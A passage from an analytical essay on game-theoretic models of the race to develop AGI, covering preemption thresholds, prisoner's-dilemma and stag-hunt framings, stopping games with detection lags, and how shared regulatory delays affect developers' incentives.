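The first developer to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost I. If the system is safe, the leader gets a share 1 − S of its value V and the follower gets S. If it is unsafe, both lose D. Deployment ends the race, so the follower never deploys a system of its own. The expected payoffs are

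$$\text{Leader: }(1-S)pV-(1-p)D-I\qquad \text{Follower: }SpV-(1-p)D$$

A developer would rather lead than follow when the first payoff exceeds the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,p}$$

This is the preemption threshold. The break-even value, which Tan calls the survival threshold, is the value at which the leader's own payoff reaches zero. Here D stays in:

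$$V=\frac{I+(1-p)D}{(1-S)\,p}$$

The table shows both for an investment of 1, a 50% chance of a safe system and a follower's share of 10%. These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative and not Tan's.

| Loss in a disaster (D) | Leading beats following above | Leader breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 24.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 113.3 |

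Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With D at 10, a system worth 2.5 is just valuable enough to start the race. The leader and follower then each expect to lose about 4.9, though they would lose nothing if neither deployed. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the system was worth 22.

A larger disaster doesn't bring deployment forward in this model. It raises the value that would justify deployment, while the value at which competition triggers it stays where it was. Tan's algebra has two slips here that don't affect the result. The proposition that the region widens with D has the wrong sign, because it subtracts the higher threshold from the lower one. The published condition for the region to exist also contains V, which cannot be right for a comparison of two values of V. The correct condition is

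$$D>\frac{S\,I}{(1-2S)(1-p)}$$

or D above 0.25 in the example. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), any disaster at all is enough.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but only once the number of firms passes a critical level, whereas Tan's result requires only two developers.

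### What happens if a developer holds back

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire keeps the peace. A first strike therefore has to beat a payoff of zero, and the threshold for striking rises with D. With the same numbers and no share for the loser, the threshold would be 12, or 22 if D doubled. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same contrast for policy readers, arguing that the advantage of being first to AGI turns a standoff into a race.

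The contrast depends more on what each side expects of the other than on the weapons. In the nuclear case, Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will too, because the rival fears retaliation. In the AGI case, the rival deploys when the other developer waits.

It also faces a rival that deploys on the same date, with a system that is exactly as likely to be safe. This is why the follower's patience buys no safety. Suppose instead that the rival would take another year. With k at 0.2, the chance of a safe system rises from 50% to 59% in that year, so holding back reduces the expected loss from disaster. If the value of the system doesn't change in the meantime, the preemption threshold becomes

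$$V>\frac{I+(p'-p)D}{(1-S)p-Sp'}$$

where p′ is the chance of safety when the rival deploys. For D = 10 the threshold rises from 2.5 to 4.9, and for D = 20 it rises to 7.2. The size of the disaster matters again. If the rival needs only one more month, the thresholds are 2.7 and 2.9, so the cancellation is a good approximation when rivals are neck and neck and a disaster is not enormous compared with the prize. It gets worse as the leader's margin grows.

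The result also requires a disaster to harm the leader and the follower equally. If the leader loses 12 and the follower loses 10, the threshold in the example doubles to 5. If the leader loses 10 and the follower loses 12, the threshold drops to zero, and a developer would want to lead even with a worthless system.

The thresholds also contain no discount rate. Tan lets V follow a random path, as economists do when they value an option to invest, but compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the best date to future work. As a result, the break-even value understates how long a developer without rivals would wait. If such a developer has a system worth 15, deploying at a 50% chance of safety earns it 1.5 on average. Waiting eight more years, until the chance is 90%, earns it 11.5, which is worth about 5.1 today at a discount rate of 10%. Competition therefore reduces the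 developer's payoff by more than the gap between Tan's two thresholds suggests.

### Why a RAND model finds room for restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, also include a disaster that hits everyone. Unlike Tan, they conclude that a large enough disaster makes restraint stable.

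In the basic game, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss c.

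With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 (again illustrative), a country's expected payoffs are:

| The country's choice | Rival takes the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerated | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival takes the baseline, a country that accelerates gains 16 and loses c. In general, the gain is (½ − x)(A − B). When c is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 16, a country that expects its rival to take the baseline prefers the baseline too.

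If the rival accelerates, however, accelerating still gains 16, and c makes no difference because the country bears it either way. This is Tan's cancellation, and it applies in only one column of the RAND table. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however terrible the disaster, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. When c exceeds 16, mutual restraint is a second, better equilibrium, but the countries have to coordinate to reach it. Restraint is risk-dominant, a test the RAND report doesn't apply, only when c exceeds 32, twice the gain from accelerating.

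Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND game models a choice made before the race begins, while Tan's developers are already racing and take a rival's acceleration as given. This description is fair, but it means Tan assumes that a rival will accelerate, which the RAND game leaves open.

The overlap is even closer with a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. There, nothing happens if neither side builds a superintelligence. A side that builds one alone either wins or causes a disaster that ruins both. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when

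$$\text{probability of disaster}>\frac{W}{W+D}$$

where W is the gain from winning. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is a 10% risk, and at 99 times as bad it is 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race has no effect on it. Above the crossover the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds.

Tan's break-even value reduces to the same formula if the investment cost and the follower's share are zero. Tan then predicts a race in the same range where, according to the post, a treaty is feasible. The two analyses have the same payoffs but differ on what each side expects the other to do.

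Tan's expectation has some logic. If the system in the example is worth less than 13.3, a developer that is sure its rival will never deploy does not want to deploy either. But the value of the system may grow, and research makes it safer, so deployment will eventually become profitable. The fear of preemption then makes that date earlier, as in Qi's release game. An agreement to wait would therefore have to hold after deployment becomes profitable, but it would not have to last forever. At a 90% chance of safety, the two thresholds in the example are 1.4 and 2.5, so most of the dangerous range has gone.

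Developers' ability to wait that long depends on whether they can see that their rivals are waiting too. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint, since in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. In a repeated version, income earned before AGI arrives also affects the choice. Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a leader who knows that its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a lagging developer that sees it is about to lose could deploy an unsafe system first. This argument is informal, since Tan's equations don't include monitoring.

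### When restraint lowers the risk

The RAND game assumes that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or two do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. In the example, if a second country's acceleration added more than 16 to the shared harm, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a model with this property. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of disaster. A pausing state can still win, though with a lower probability, and its system carries no risk. Each state's choice therefore changes the chance of disaster, so the harm from a disaster doesn't cancel out when the state compares racing with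 pausing.

For two equal rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that a state that pauses while its rival races cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The overall risk of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing is still the better choice if a disaster is more than 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival also pauses, a factor of 1.6 is enough. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 2.2 and 0.8, because a head start is then a weaker predictor of who will win.

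The leading state loses less by pausing. Suppose it would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice. It then pauses against a racing rival once a disaster is about as bad as a win is good, while the lagging state keeps racing until a disaster is 3.7 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds "Subversion".

The model's "pause" is slower, safer development, because a state that had stopped completely could not win 18% of the time. If its chance of winning were zero, the risk would be 15% whether it paused or raced, and the harm from a disaster would cancel out, as in Tan's model. Restraint against a determined racer therefore makes sense here only for a developer that stays in the race. Roussel and colleagues use the result to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but their formulas support a careful programme much better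 than a unilateral halt. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

Restraint can also lower the risk if the loser's system is dangerous too. The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's system matters, but its author notes in a comment that if the loser's misaligned system could also cause a disaster, mutual restraint might be the only equilibrium at high levels of risk.

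### Racing because one thinks oneself safer

The cancellation in Tan's model also fails when a developer believes that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The disaster then makes the race worse. With a winner-takes-all prize, the gain from leading instead of following is

$$p_{own}V-I+D\,(p_{own}-p_{rival})$$

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the expected harm that a developer believes it prevents by winning the race, and it grows with D.

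Suppose the investment is 1, the loss from a disaster is 10, and the developer's own system has a 50% chance of being safe. If the developer thinks its rival's system is equally safe, it wants to lead once its own system is worth 2. That threshold falls to 1 if it puts the rival's chance at 45%, and to zero at 40%. If the disaster is twice as bad, the threshold reaches zero at 45%. The threshold is therefore lowest for a developer that fears disaster most and trusts its rival least.

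The formula also works in the other direction, which Tan doesn't discuss. A developer that puts its rival's chance at 60% will not lead until the system is worth 4. If the two agreed about who was safer, the less careful one would have a reason to step back, and a larger disaster would strengthen that reason. The problem arises when each believes it is the safer one, which seems likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

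As evidence that developers think this way, Tan cites the public reasoning of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each has presented his company's place at the frontier as a safeguard against worse alternatives. This shows that the argument is common, but not how much it drives decisions, because a company that only wanted the prize would also have good reason to make it.

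Tan is pessimistic about warning shots, meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to end the race. If an accident makes developers think a disaster would be worse, D rises. This leaves the preemption threshold unchanged if they are equally safe and lowers it if each thinks itself safer than its rivals. But an accident could also convince developers that their own systems are less likely to be safe. In the basic example, cutting the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 25% doubles the preemption threshold from 2.5 to 5. Developers would then hesitate because an unsafe system wins no prize, even though their fear of the disaster itself still cancels out.

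### Sharing the prize or charging the leader

Since the preemption threshold depends on the follower's share, Tan proposes raising that share, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. The suicide region closes when the share reaches

$$S^*=\frac{(1-p)D}{I+2(1-p)D}$$

which is about 45% in the example. At that share, leading and following both have an expected payoff of zero when the system is worth 22, so the preemption threshold, the break-even value and the planner's threshold all coincide. Smaller shares help much less. At 30% the preemption threshold is only 5, and at 40% it is 10. If the disaster is twice as bad, the required share is 48%, and it approaches one half as the disaster grows.

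Sharing more than this creates the opposite problem. With 48% sharing in the original example, deployment is worthwhile for the leader once the system is worth about 23, but leading doesn't beat following until it is worth 50. Between those values, each developer would prefer that the other invest and go first. Tan accepts some excess delay as a buffer, arguing that nobody knows the true values of D and p and that a late benefit is easier to recover from than a catastrophe.

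The other remedy is to charge only the leader, so that the two developers' harms differ. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2D for an unsafe deployment (20 in the example) raises the preemption threshold to the planner's. At that threshold the leader would still expect to lose 5, because the follower also expects to lose 5, but the combined expected payoff of the two developers and whoever receives the payment would be zero.

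No court could collect after an existential disaster, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and to forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. This proposal doesn't quite match the equations, in which the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If developers forfeited the deposit for every uncertified deployment, a deposit of 10 would be enough in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and defends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. With the follower's share back at 10%, a liability of 1, the same as the investment, would raise the preemption threshold from 2.5 to 3.75.

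## Stopping development when rivals learn of it late

In Tan's model, developers face the risk only once, when the leader deploys, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* development itself is dangerous. Progress exposes both firms to a hazard that ends only when both have stopped. Safety then requires the most extreme form of delay, because a firm that stops gives up all further progress.

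The analysis starts from two remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### When a firm wants to stop

The two firms start with equal technology and advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm's yearly profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so a firm that has stopped earns less as its rival advances. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. The risk of disaster at any moment depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it falls to zero once both firms have stopped. For example, a disaster might strike when the technology crosses some unknown threshold, which cannot happen if neither firm is advancing.

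Suppose the rival has already stopped, and the firm considers continuing for a short while. Continuing raises all of the firm's future profits by some proportion, and it may also wipe them out. The firm therefore continues as long as

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(x,y)}{\partial x}>\lambda(x)$$

where π is its yearly profit, x its own technology, y its rival's, and λ(x) the hazard. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from the firm's own progress. If another year of progress adds profit at a rate of 20% a year and the hazard is 15% a year, the firm continues. The discount rate is missing because the profit earned while continuing exactly makes up for receiving the rest later.

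If the rival will never stop, racing is better for the firm however high the hazard is. The hazard is the same whether the firm races or stops, so it cancels out, as the harm does in Tan's model.

The size of the hazard determines whether firms are in a prisoner's dilemma or only need to coordinate. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year, so equal progress raises both firms' profits at 25% a year. The first and third columns below follow from the paper's formulas, though Fudenberg and Koh don't present the cases this way.

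| Hazard per year | If the rival stops, a firm prefers to | The two firms together do best if both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | continue | continue |
| 25% to 50% | continue | stop |
| Above 50% | stop | stop |

In the middle row, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, although both would gain from stopping. In the bottom row, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The two chief executives' remarks fit that row best. The top row resembles a case in the author's comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where risk is very low and both sides prefer racing to pausing if winning gains a side more than losing costs it.

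### Two limits on how far the race goes

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outgrows the gain from progress, the race cannot last forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the technology ends up between two limits.

The upper limit, or ceiling, is the date at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was frozen at its current position. That belief is too optimistic while the rival is still moving, so a firm that would stop even under it has good reason to stop. The proof has two steps:

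1. Suppose one firm has stopped at or before the ceiling and the other reaches the ceiling alone. The remaining firm really does face a frozen rival, so it stops at once. If the rival stopped earlier and is further behind, the case for stopping is stronger, because the model assumes that progress adds proportionally less to profit when the rival is weaker.
2. Now suppose both firms reach the ceiling. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and, by step 1, stop too. If it continues instead, it earns at most what it would have earned beside a frozen rival, and that is already less than it gets by stopping. So neither continues.

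The lower limit, or floor, is the date when a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. A firm left alone in the race has at least as strong a reason to continue as the monopolist, since its rival is at least as advanced as the monopolist's. The race could therefore end before the floor only if both firms stopped at the same instant. But then either firm could gain by continuing a moment longer, because it would be alone in the race and could pull ahead.

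The same reasoning rules out a joint stop at any date before the ceiling. Either both firms stop at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other follows, also before the ceiling.

### An example with market shares

Fudenberg and Koh's main illustration divides the market according to relative technology. A firm with technology x facing a rival with technology y gets the share

$$\frac{e^{\gamma x}}{e^{\gamma x}+e^{\gamma y}}$$

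where γ, the share sensitivity, measures how much a lead is worth. With γ = 1, a one-year lead gives a firm 73% of the market. The proportional gain from progress is then γ times the rival's share.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the market is worth a fixed 100 a year and the hazard is 0.1t, so it reaches 10% a year after one year and 50% after five. The paper uses a hazard that grows exponentially, so these figures are not its own. Two level firms each have half the market, so the gain from progress is 0.5 and the ceiling is at five years. A monopolist gains $1/(e^t+1)$, which falls until it equals the hazard at about 1.6 years. "Monopolist" is a loose term here, because the rival still holds about 16% of the market at that point.

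| Share sensitivity | Share after a one-year lead | Floor (years) | Ceiling (years) | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.6 | 5 | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 10 | 99% |

The ceiling rises in proportion to the share sensitivity, because it depends on how much tied firms gain by getting slightly ahead. The floor hardly moves. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in their version. Their floor rises a little with the sensitivity and then falls, because at high sensitivity a monopolist soon has almost the whole market and little left to gain.

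Stopping at the ceiling is therefore not safe. With a sensitivity of 1, the firms could race for five years, by which time a disaster is more likely than not, even though each firm can see exactly what the other is doing.

In this example, the firms stop before the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium to show that one always exists. In it, one firm is expected to stop first and picks its favourite date, knowing how the other will respond. With a discount rate of 10%, this equilibrium has the following outcomes.

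| Outcome | Total value to the first firm to stop | Total value to the other firm | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at the start | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| One stops at 2.9 years, the other at 3.5 | 256 | 373 | 46% |
| Both stop at 5 years | 231 | 231 | 71% |
| Neither ever stops | 157 | 157 | 100% |

The second row is the equilibrium. The firm that stops at 2.9 years ends up with about 35% of the market, but it prefers this to both firms stopping at five years because stopping early makes its rival stop earlier too. The rival has little left to gain against a competitor that is no longer developing, so it stops about seven months later. Both firms waiting for the ceiling is not an equilibrium, since either could do better by stopping at 2.9 years.

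Both firms would do best if both stopped at the start, because the market is fixed and the race only moves shares around. They can't manage this on their own, because if one stopped on the first day, the other would carry on for 1.6 years and take 84% of the market. The size of the loss therefore depends on the firms' inability to commit, which observation alone doesn't fix. These payoffs also cover only the firms' profits, and counting the harm a disaster does to everybody else would make stopping early look better still.

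### Learning late that a rival has stopped

In Fudenberg and Koh's second version, news that a rival has stopped arrives only after a detection lag of random length, and it doesn't include when the rival stopped. If no news has arrived, the rival may still be racing or may already have stopped.

During the lag before its rival finds out, the firm that stops first loses ground and still faces the hazard, because the rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh measure this in a simplified race with the profit rates used above (50% and 25%), a 10% discount rate and a constant hazard of 1 a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster in any one year. The hazard is so high that each firm would stop immediately if it saw the other stop. The table gives the value of each choice in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, calculated from the paper's formulas taking the time unit as a year.

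| Average detection lag | Stop first, against a rival that races until it finds out | Race beside a rival that has already stopped, until the news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Six months | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Two years | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Each firm gets 10 if both stop together and 1.2 if both race forever. A firm always prefers stopping second to stopping first, so each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, a situation economists call a war of attrition.

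When rivals learn of a stop after an average lag of 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. At longer lags, endless racing is an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, neither gains by stopping, and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist at these lags. Fudenberg and Koh prove that at average lags shorter than 15 years, this simplified race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

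Fifteen years sounds generous, but the limit depends heavily on the numbers. The longest average lag that rules out endless racing is

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\,\alpha}$$

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. With α at 30%, β at 3%, a discount rate of 30% and a hazard of 31%, the limit is a little over five months. Impatient firms with much to gain from progress need quick news. A higher hazard makes stopping easier to sustain, and so, more surprisingly, does a rival that does more damage to one's profit. The firm that stops suffers that damage only until the rival finds out, whereas two firms that race forever inflict it on each other for good.

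Fast detection also limits how long a war of attrition can last. In the paper's example, with a one-month detection lag, outlasting the rival is worth about half a year's profit. Racing together destroys value at a rate of 7.5 years' profit per year, so another month of it destroys more than outlasting the rival is worth. A shorter lag reduces the value of outlasting the rival, and the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion.

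Fudenberg and Koh prove a general limit on how far technology overshoots the ceiling on average. With ω as the number of detections per year (12 for a one-month lag), the overshoot is at most

$$\frac{1}{\omega}+\frac{e\,\Lambda}{\kappa\,(\omega-\omega_{cap})},\qquad \omega_{cap}=\frac{e\,\Lambda\,(r+\Lambda)}{\kappa}$$

Here κ is the lowest rate at which a rival's progress erodes profit, and Λ is the highest value of the hazard and the erosion rate combined. In the paper's example, κ is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25, so the guarantee applies only if the average lag is under about 20 days. Even then, the average overshoot can be up to five months with a one-week lag and about two weeks with a one-day lag. These are worst cases over all equilibria, and the actual delay may be much shorter, but the theorem guarantees little when monitoring is only decent.

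### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

So far each firm has known that its rival is a rational profit-maximiser. In the third version, it fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", although a rival that thought the risk negligible would behave the same way.

A firm that stops beside such a rival gets 0.74 years' profit, 0.44 less than the 1.18 it would get by racing. It weighs this loss against what it gains by stopping if the rival turns out to be rational, which depends on how the two would come to stop. If the firm stops first, its gain is the profit from stopping first minus the profit from racing forever. If both are expected to stop on the same date, the firm could instead race on until it learns whether the rival has stopped, so its gain from stopping on time is only the profit from a joint stop minus the profit from waiting.

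With an average lag of two years, the numbers give three zones:

- If a firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, two equilibria exist. In one, rational firms stop immediately. In the other, nobody stops.
- Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than join an endless race, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most the square of a ratio, the odds of rationality at the 17% boundary divided by the actual odds. At 50% it is at most 4%.

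These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth 10 in this example and a race only 1.2. The result for the top zone also applies only when both firms are rational. If each firm has a 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, in which case disaster is certain whatever the other firm does.

Faster detection doesn't always help. Take firms that think their rival is about 8% likely to be rational.

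| Average detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 2.3 years | Rational firms may stop together at once, or nobody stops |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Nobody ever stops |
| Shorter than about 7 months | Endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |

When firms learn late that a rival has stopped, a firm that waits to check before stopping may race for years against a competitor that has already quit, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. Quicker detection shortens this wasted racing, so each firm prefers to check first and the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will soon follow. Firms then stop again, but one after the other instead of both at once.

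Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper's conclusion in his newsletter Import AI (2026) as a need for some transparency about development and for rivals that firms can regard as trustworthy and rational. This is fair at the extremes, but in between, the effects of transparency and trust don't simply add together. A monitoring scheme that cuts the lag from three years to one could remove the only good equilibrium available to firms that distrust each other.

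It is unclear how much this reversal matters in practice, because it happens at levels of trust so low that firms would hardly be discussing a joint pause. The reason for it probably still applies, since each party would like to verify that the others have stopped before stopping itself, and if they all wait to verify, the pause never starts.

### Stopping for good, at equal speed, with two firms

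Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that a firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure before it could restart. Few of the pauses that developers discuss are irreversible in this way. Irreversibility means that the first firm to stop gives up more, because it can never catch up, but it also makes the stop more convincing. A rival that sees the firm stop knows that the danger from that firm has ended for good, which it couldn't know if the firm could resume next month.

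The follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms change speed at any time, so a stop need not be final. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than capability can, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means keeping level with that research. It benefits the two firms jointly only if the hazard outweighs the growth they give up. If advancing together at maximum speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half that speed, a constant hazard must be at least 5% a year for pacing to be worthwhile. As the hazard rises, racing is at first the only equilibrium, then both racing and pacing are equilibria, and finally only pacing is. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less growth by pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when research nearly keeps up with capability.

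The follow-up also changes what firms are slow to see, from a rival's restraint in *Racing to Ruin* to a rival's progress. New capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a fixed time before deployment. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so breaking away from a common pace becomes more tempting.

Whether stopping removes the danger matters as much as whether the stop is permanent. In an appendix to *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard stays at its highest level after everyone has stopped. A firm then compares the gain from progress with a loss of λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. In the market-share example, the gain is 50% a year, while the loss is 100% at the start but only 17% after five years. Firms that watched each other closely could stop on the first day, but by the fifth year the hazard would be so high that protecting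 future profits would hardly be worth giving up the gain. Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling doesn't cover this case because their assumptions exclude it. The example does suggest that a late stop is much harder to justify to shareholders if existing systems stay dangerous.

Firms that move at equal speed stay level until one stops. If one were two years ahead in the example, it would have 88% of the market and gain only about 12% a year from further progress, so it would stop at a much lower hazard than the 50% that level firms accept. The laggard would still have strong reason to continue, and in this model it could do so without adding any risk until it caught up. The leader might then hold back only until the gap closed. The pacing strategy in the follow-up is similar: the follower races until it catches up, and the leader may pause in the meantime.

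The proof of the ceiling extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows that the others will stop in turn, but the ceiling moves. In the market-share example, five level firms would each have a fifth of the market and gain 80% a year from progress, which puts the ceiling at eight years instead of five and the chance of disaster by then at 96%. The ceiling does not fall if several active firms are more dangerous than one. Fudenberg and Koh show that it still depends on the hazard a single firm creates, because the last firm in the race has to be willing to stop. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also race harder in a crowded market, and consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

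The results on detection and trust cover only two firms. More rivals would probably make both problems worse, because a firm that stops needs every rival to notice and follow. If each rival is independently 90% likely to be rational rather than the type that never stops, the chance that all of them are rational falls from 90% with one rival to 66% with four.

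## Delays that all rivals accept together

If every competitor joins a pause, which is the condition Hassabis set for supporting one, no firm has to fear that its rivals will use the time to overtake it. In the small game with a prize of 100, a developer that delayed for six months lost about 31 if it waited alone and about 2.4 if its rival waited too. But the loss is that small only if the delay leaves the gap between the rivals unchanged, and some proposed delays would change it.

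### A waiting period in the release-date game

Suppose a regulator requires each firm in Qi's release game to submit its product for review and wait a fixed time Δ before releasing it. The regulator also freezes the product, so a firm that submits at date x releases at x + Δ with the quality it had at x. With *a* as the first mover's market share, the payoffs become

$$\text{Leader: } e^{-r\Delta}\,a\,V(x)\qquad \text{Follower: } e^{-r\Delta}\,(1-a)\,V(t_M)$$

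A required wait between submission and release shrinks both firms' payoffs by the same factor. This factor cancels when a firm compares leading with following, so the leader submits at the preemption time, which is when it would have released without the rule. With a 60% share for the first mover, a discount rate of 0.1 and a wait of 0.5, the leader submits at 0.72 and releases at 1.22, and the follower submits at 2.40 and releases at 2.90. Product quality doesn't change, and each firm's payoff falls from 0.286 to 0.272.

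Qi claims that such a rule backfires because firms submit earlier by the full length of the wait, and so release a worse product on the same date as before. Qi calls this the preprint's most striking result, but the proof does not support it. The proof sets the two payoffs equal, divides both by $e^{-r\Delta}$ and correctly arrives at the condition for the game without a delay, whose solution is the preemption time t*. Yet the next line gives the submission date as t* − Δ. In the example that date would be 0.22, when leading is worth 0.11 and following 0.27, so neither firm would want to submit first.

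The correction also changes the delay's effect on society. Qi reports that a short delay lowers the value to society from −0.587 to −1.144 when the first-mover share is 70%. If the firms submit at t*, the delay postpones all benefits and harms equally, and the value becomes about −0.576. This is slightly better than the value without a delay because the net harm comes later.

Qi adds that the rule would work if firms could keep improving their products while they wait, because release would move to t* + Δ. That doesn't follow either. The payoff in that case depends only on the release date, so a firm that wants to release at t* submits Δ earlier and keeps working. The product comes out on the same date with the same quality, so the rule has no effect unless the wait is longer than t*. The early submission that Qi warns about therefore happens when firms can keep developing, and in that case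 it does no harm.

A shared delay adds development time only if it starts from an event that a firm can't trigger early by filing a form, such as reaching a measured level of capability. The review must also take the same time for every firm. If a regulator needs six months for the leader's unfamiliar system and three for the follower's familiar one, a follower that submits less than three months after the leader will release first.

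### Four ways to wait six months

In this example, the leader is three months ahead of its rival and reaches a capability threshold today. Each developer needs twelve more months of work after reaching the threshold to finish. As before, the first to finish gets 80, the second gets 20, a tie gives each 50, and both discount at 10% a year. The illustrative figures below compare four six-month delays.

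| Design | Leader finishes in month | Follower finishes in month | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 12 | 15 | 72.4 | 17.6 |
| Each developer tests for six months on reaching the threshold | 18 | 21 | 68.9 | 16.8 |
| Everyone stops all work for six months | 18 | 21 | 68.9 | 16.8 |
| Everyone stops only work above the threshold for six months | 18 | 18 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
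| Only the leader waits six months | 18 | 15 | 17.2 | 70.6 |

The first two delays keep the three-month gap, and the leader loses only 3.5. The leader loses 29 under a halt that covers only work above the threshold, because the follower keeps working until month three, and then both wait until month six. A one-month halt of this kind would close only one month of the gap. If the leader waits alone, it finishes three months behind.

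The two gap-preserving designs differ if the rule collapses early. Suppose it lapses in month four. Under individual tests, the follower will have reached the threshold by then, so both can continue from the same point and the leader loses its advantage. Under a halt to all work, the follower is still three months behind whenever the halt ends. A leader that doubts the rule will last should therefore prefer the complete halt, even though both designs would delay it equally if the rule held.

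Small differences in a law's wording can also turn a shared delay into a leader-only delay. If the law imposed the test only on systems that advance the industry's frontier, a follower that reached a level its rival had already passed would be exempt.

### Rivals outside the agreement

A common delay slows only the developers who join it. If a third developer, five months behind the leader, stays out of the complete halt, it finishes in month 17, ahead of both participants. The leader can keep first place only if its lead over the nearest outsider is longer than the delay, however far behind the other participants are.

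American laboratories' lead over Chinese developers limits how long they could pause alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in a later essay that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American delay of a year or two would therefore use up the lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

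Amodei wants to avoid that outcome partly by slowing the outsiders. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against the theft of models. A measure that slows an outsider by six months protects the leader's position as well as the outsider joining a six-month delay would, but it may also make the outsider less willing to join. Alberto describes the September reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development.

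### Work that accumulates during a pause

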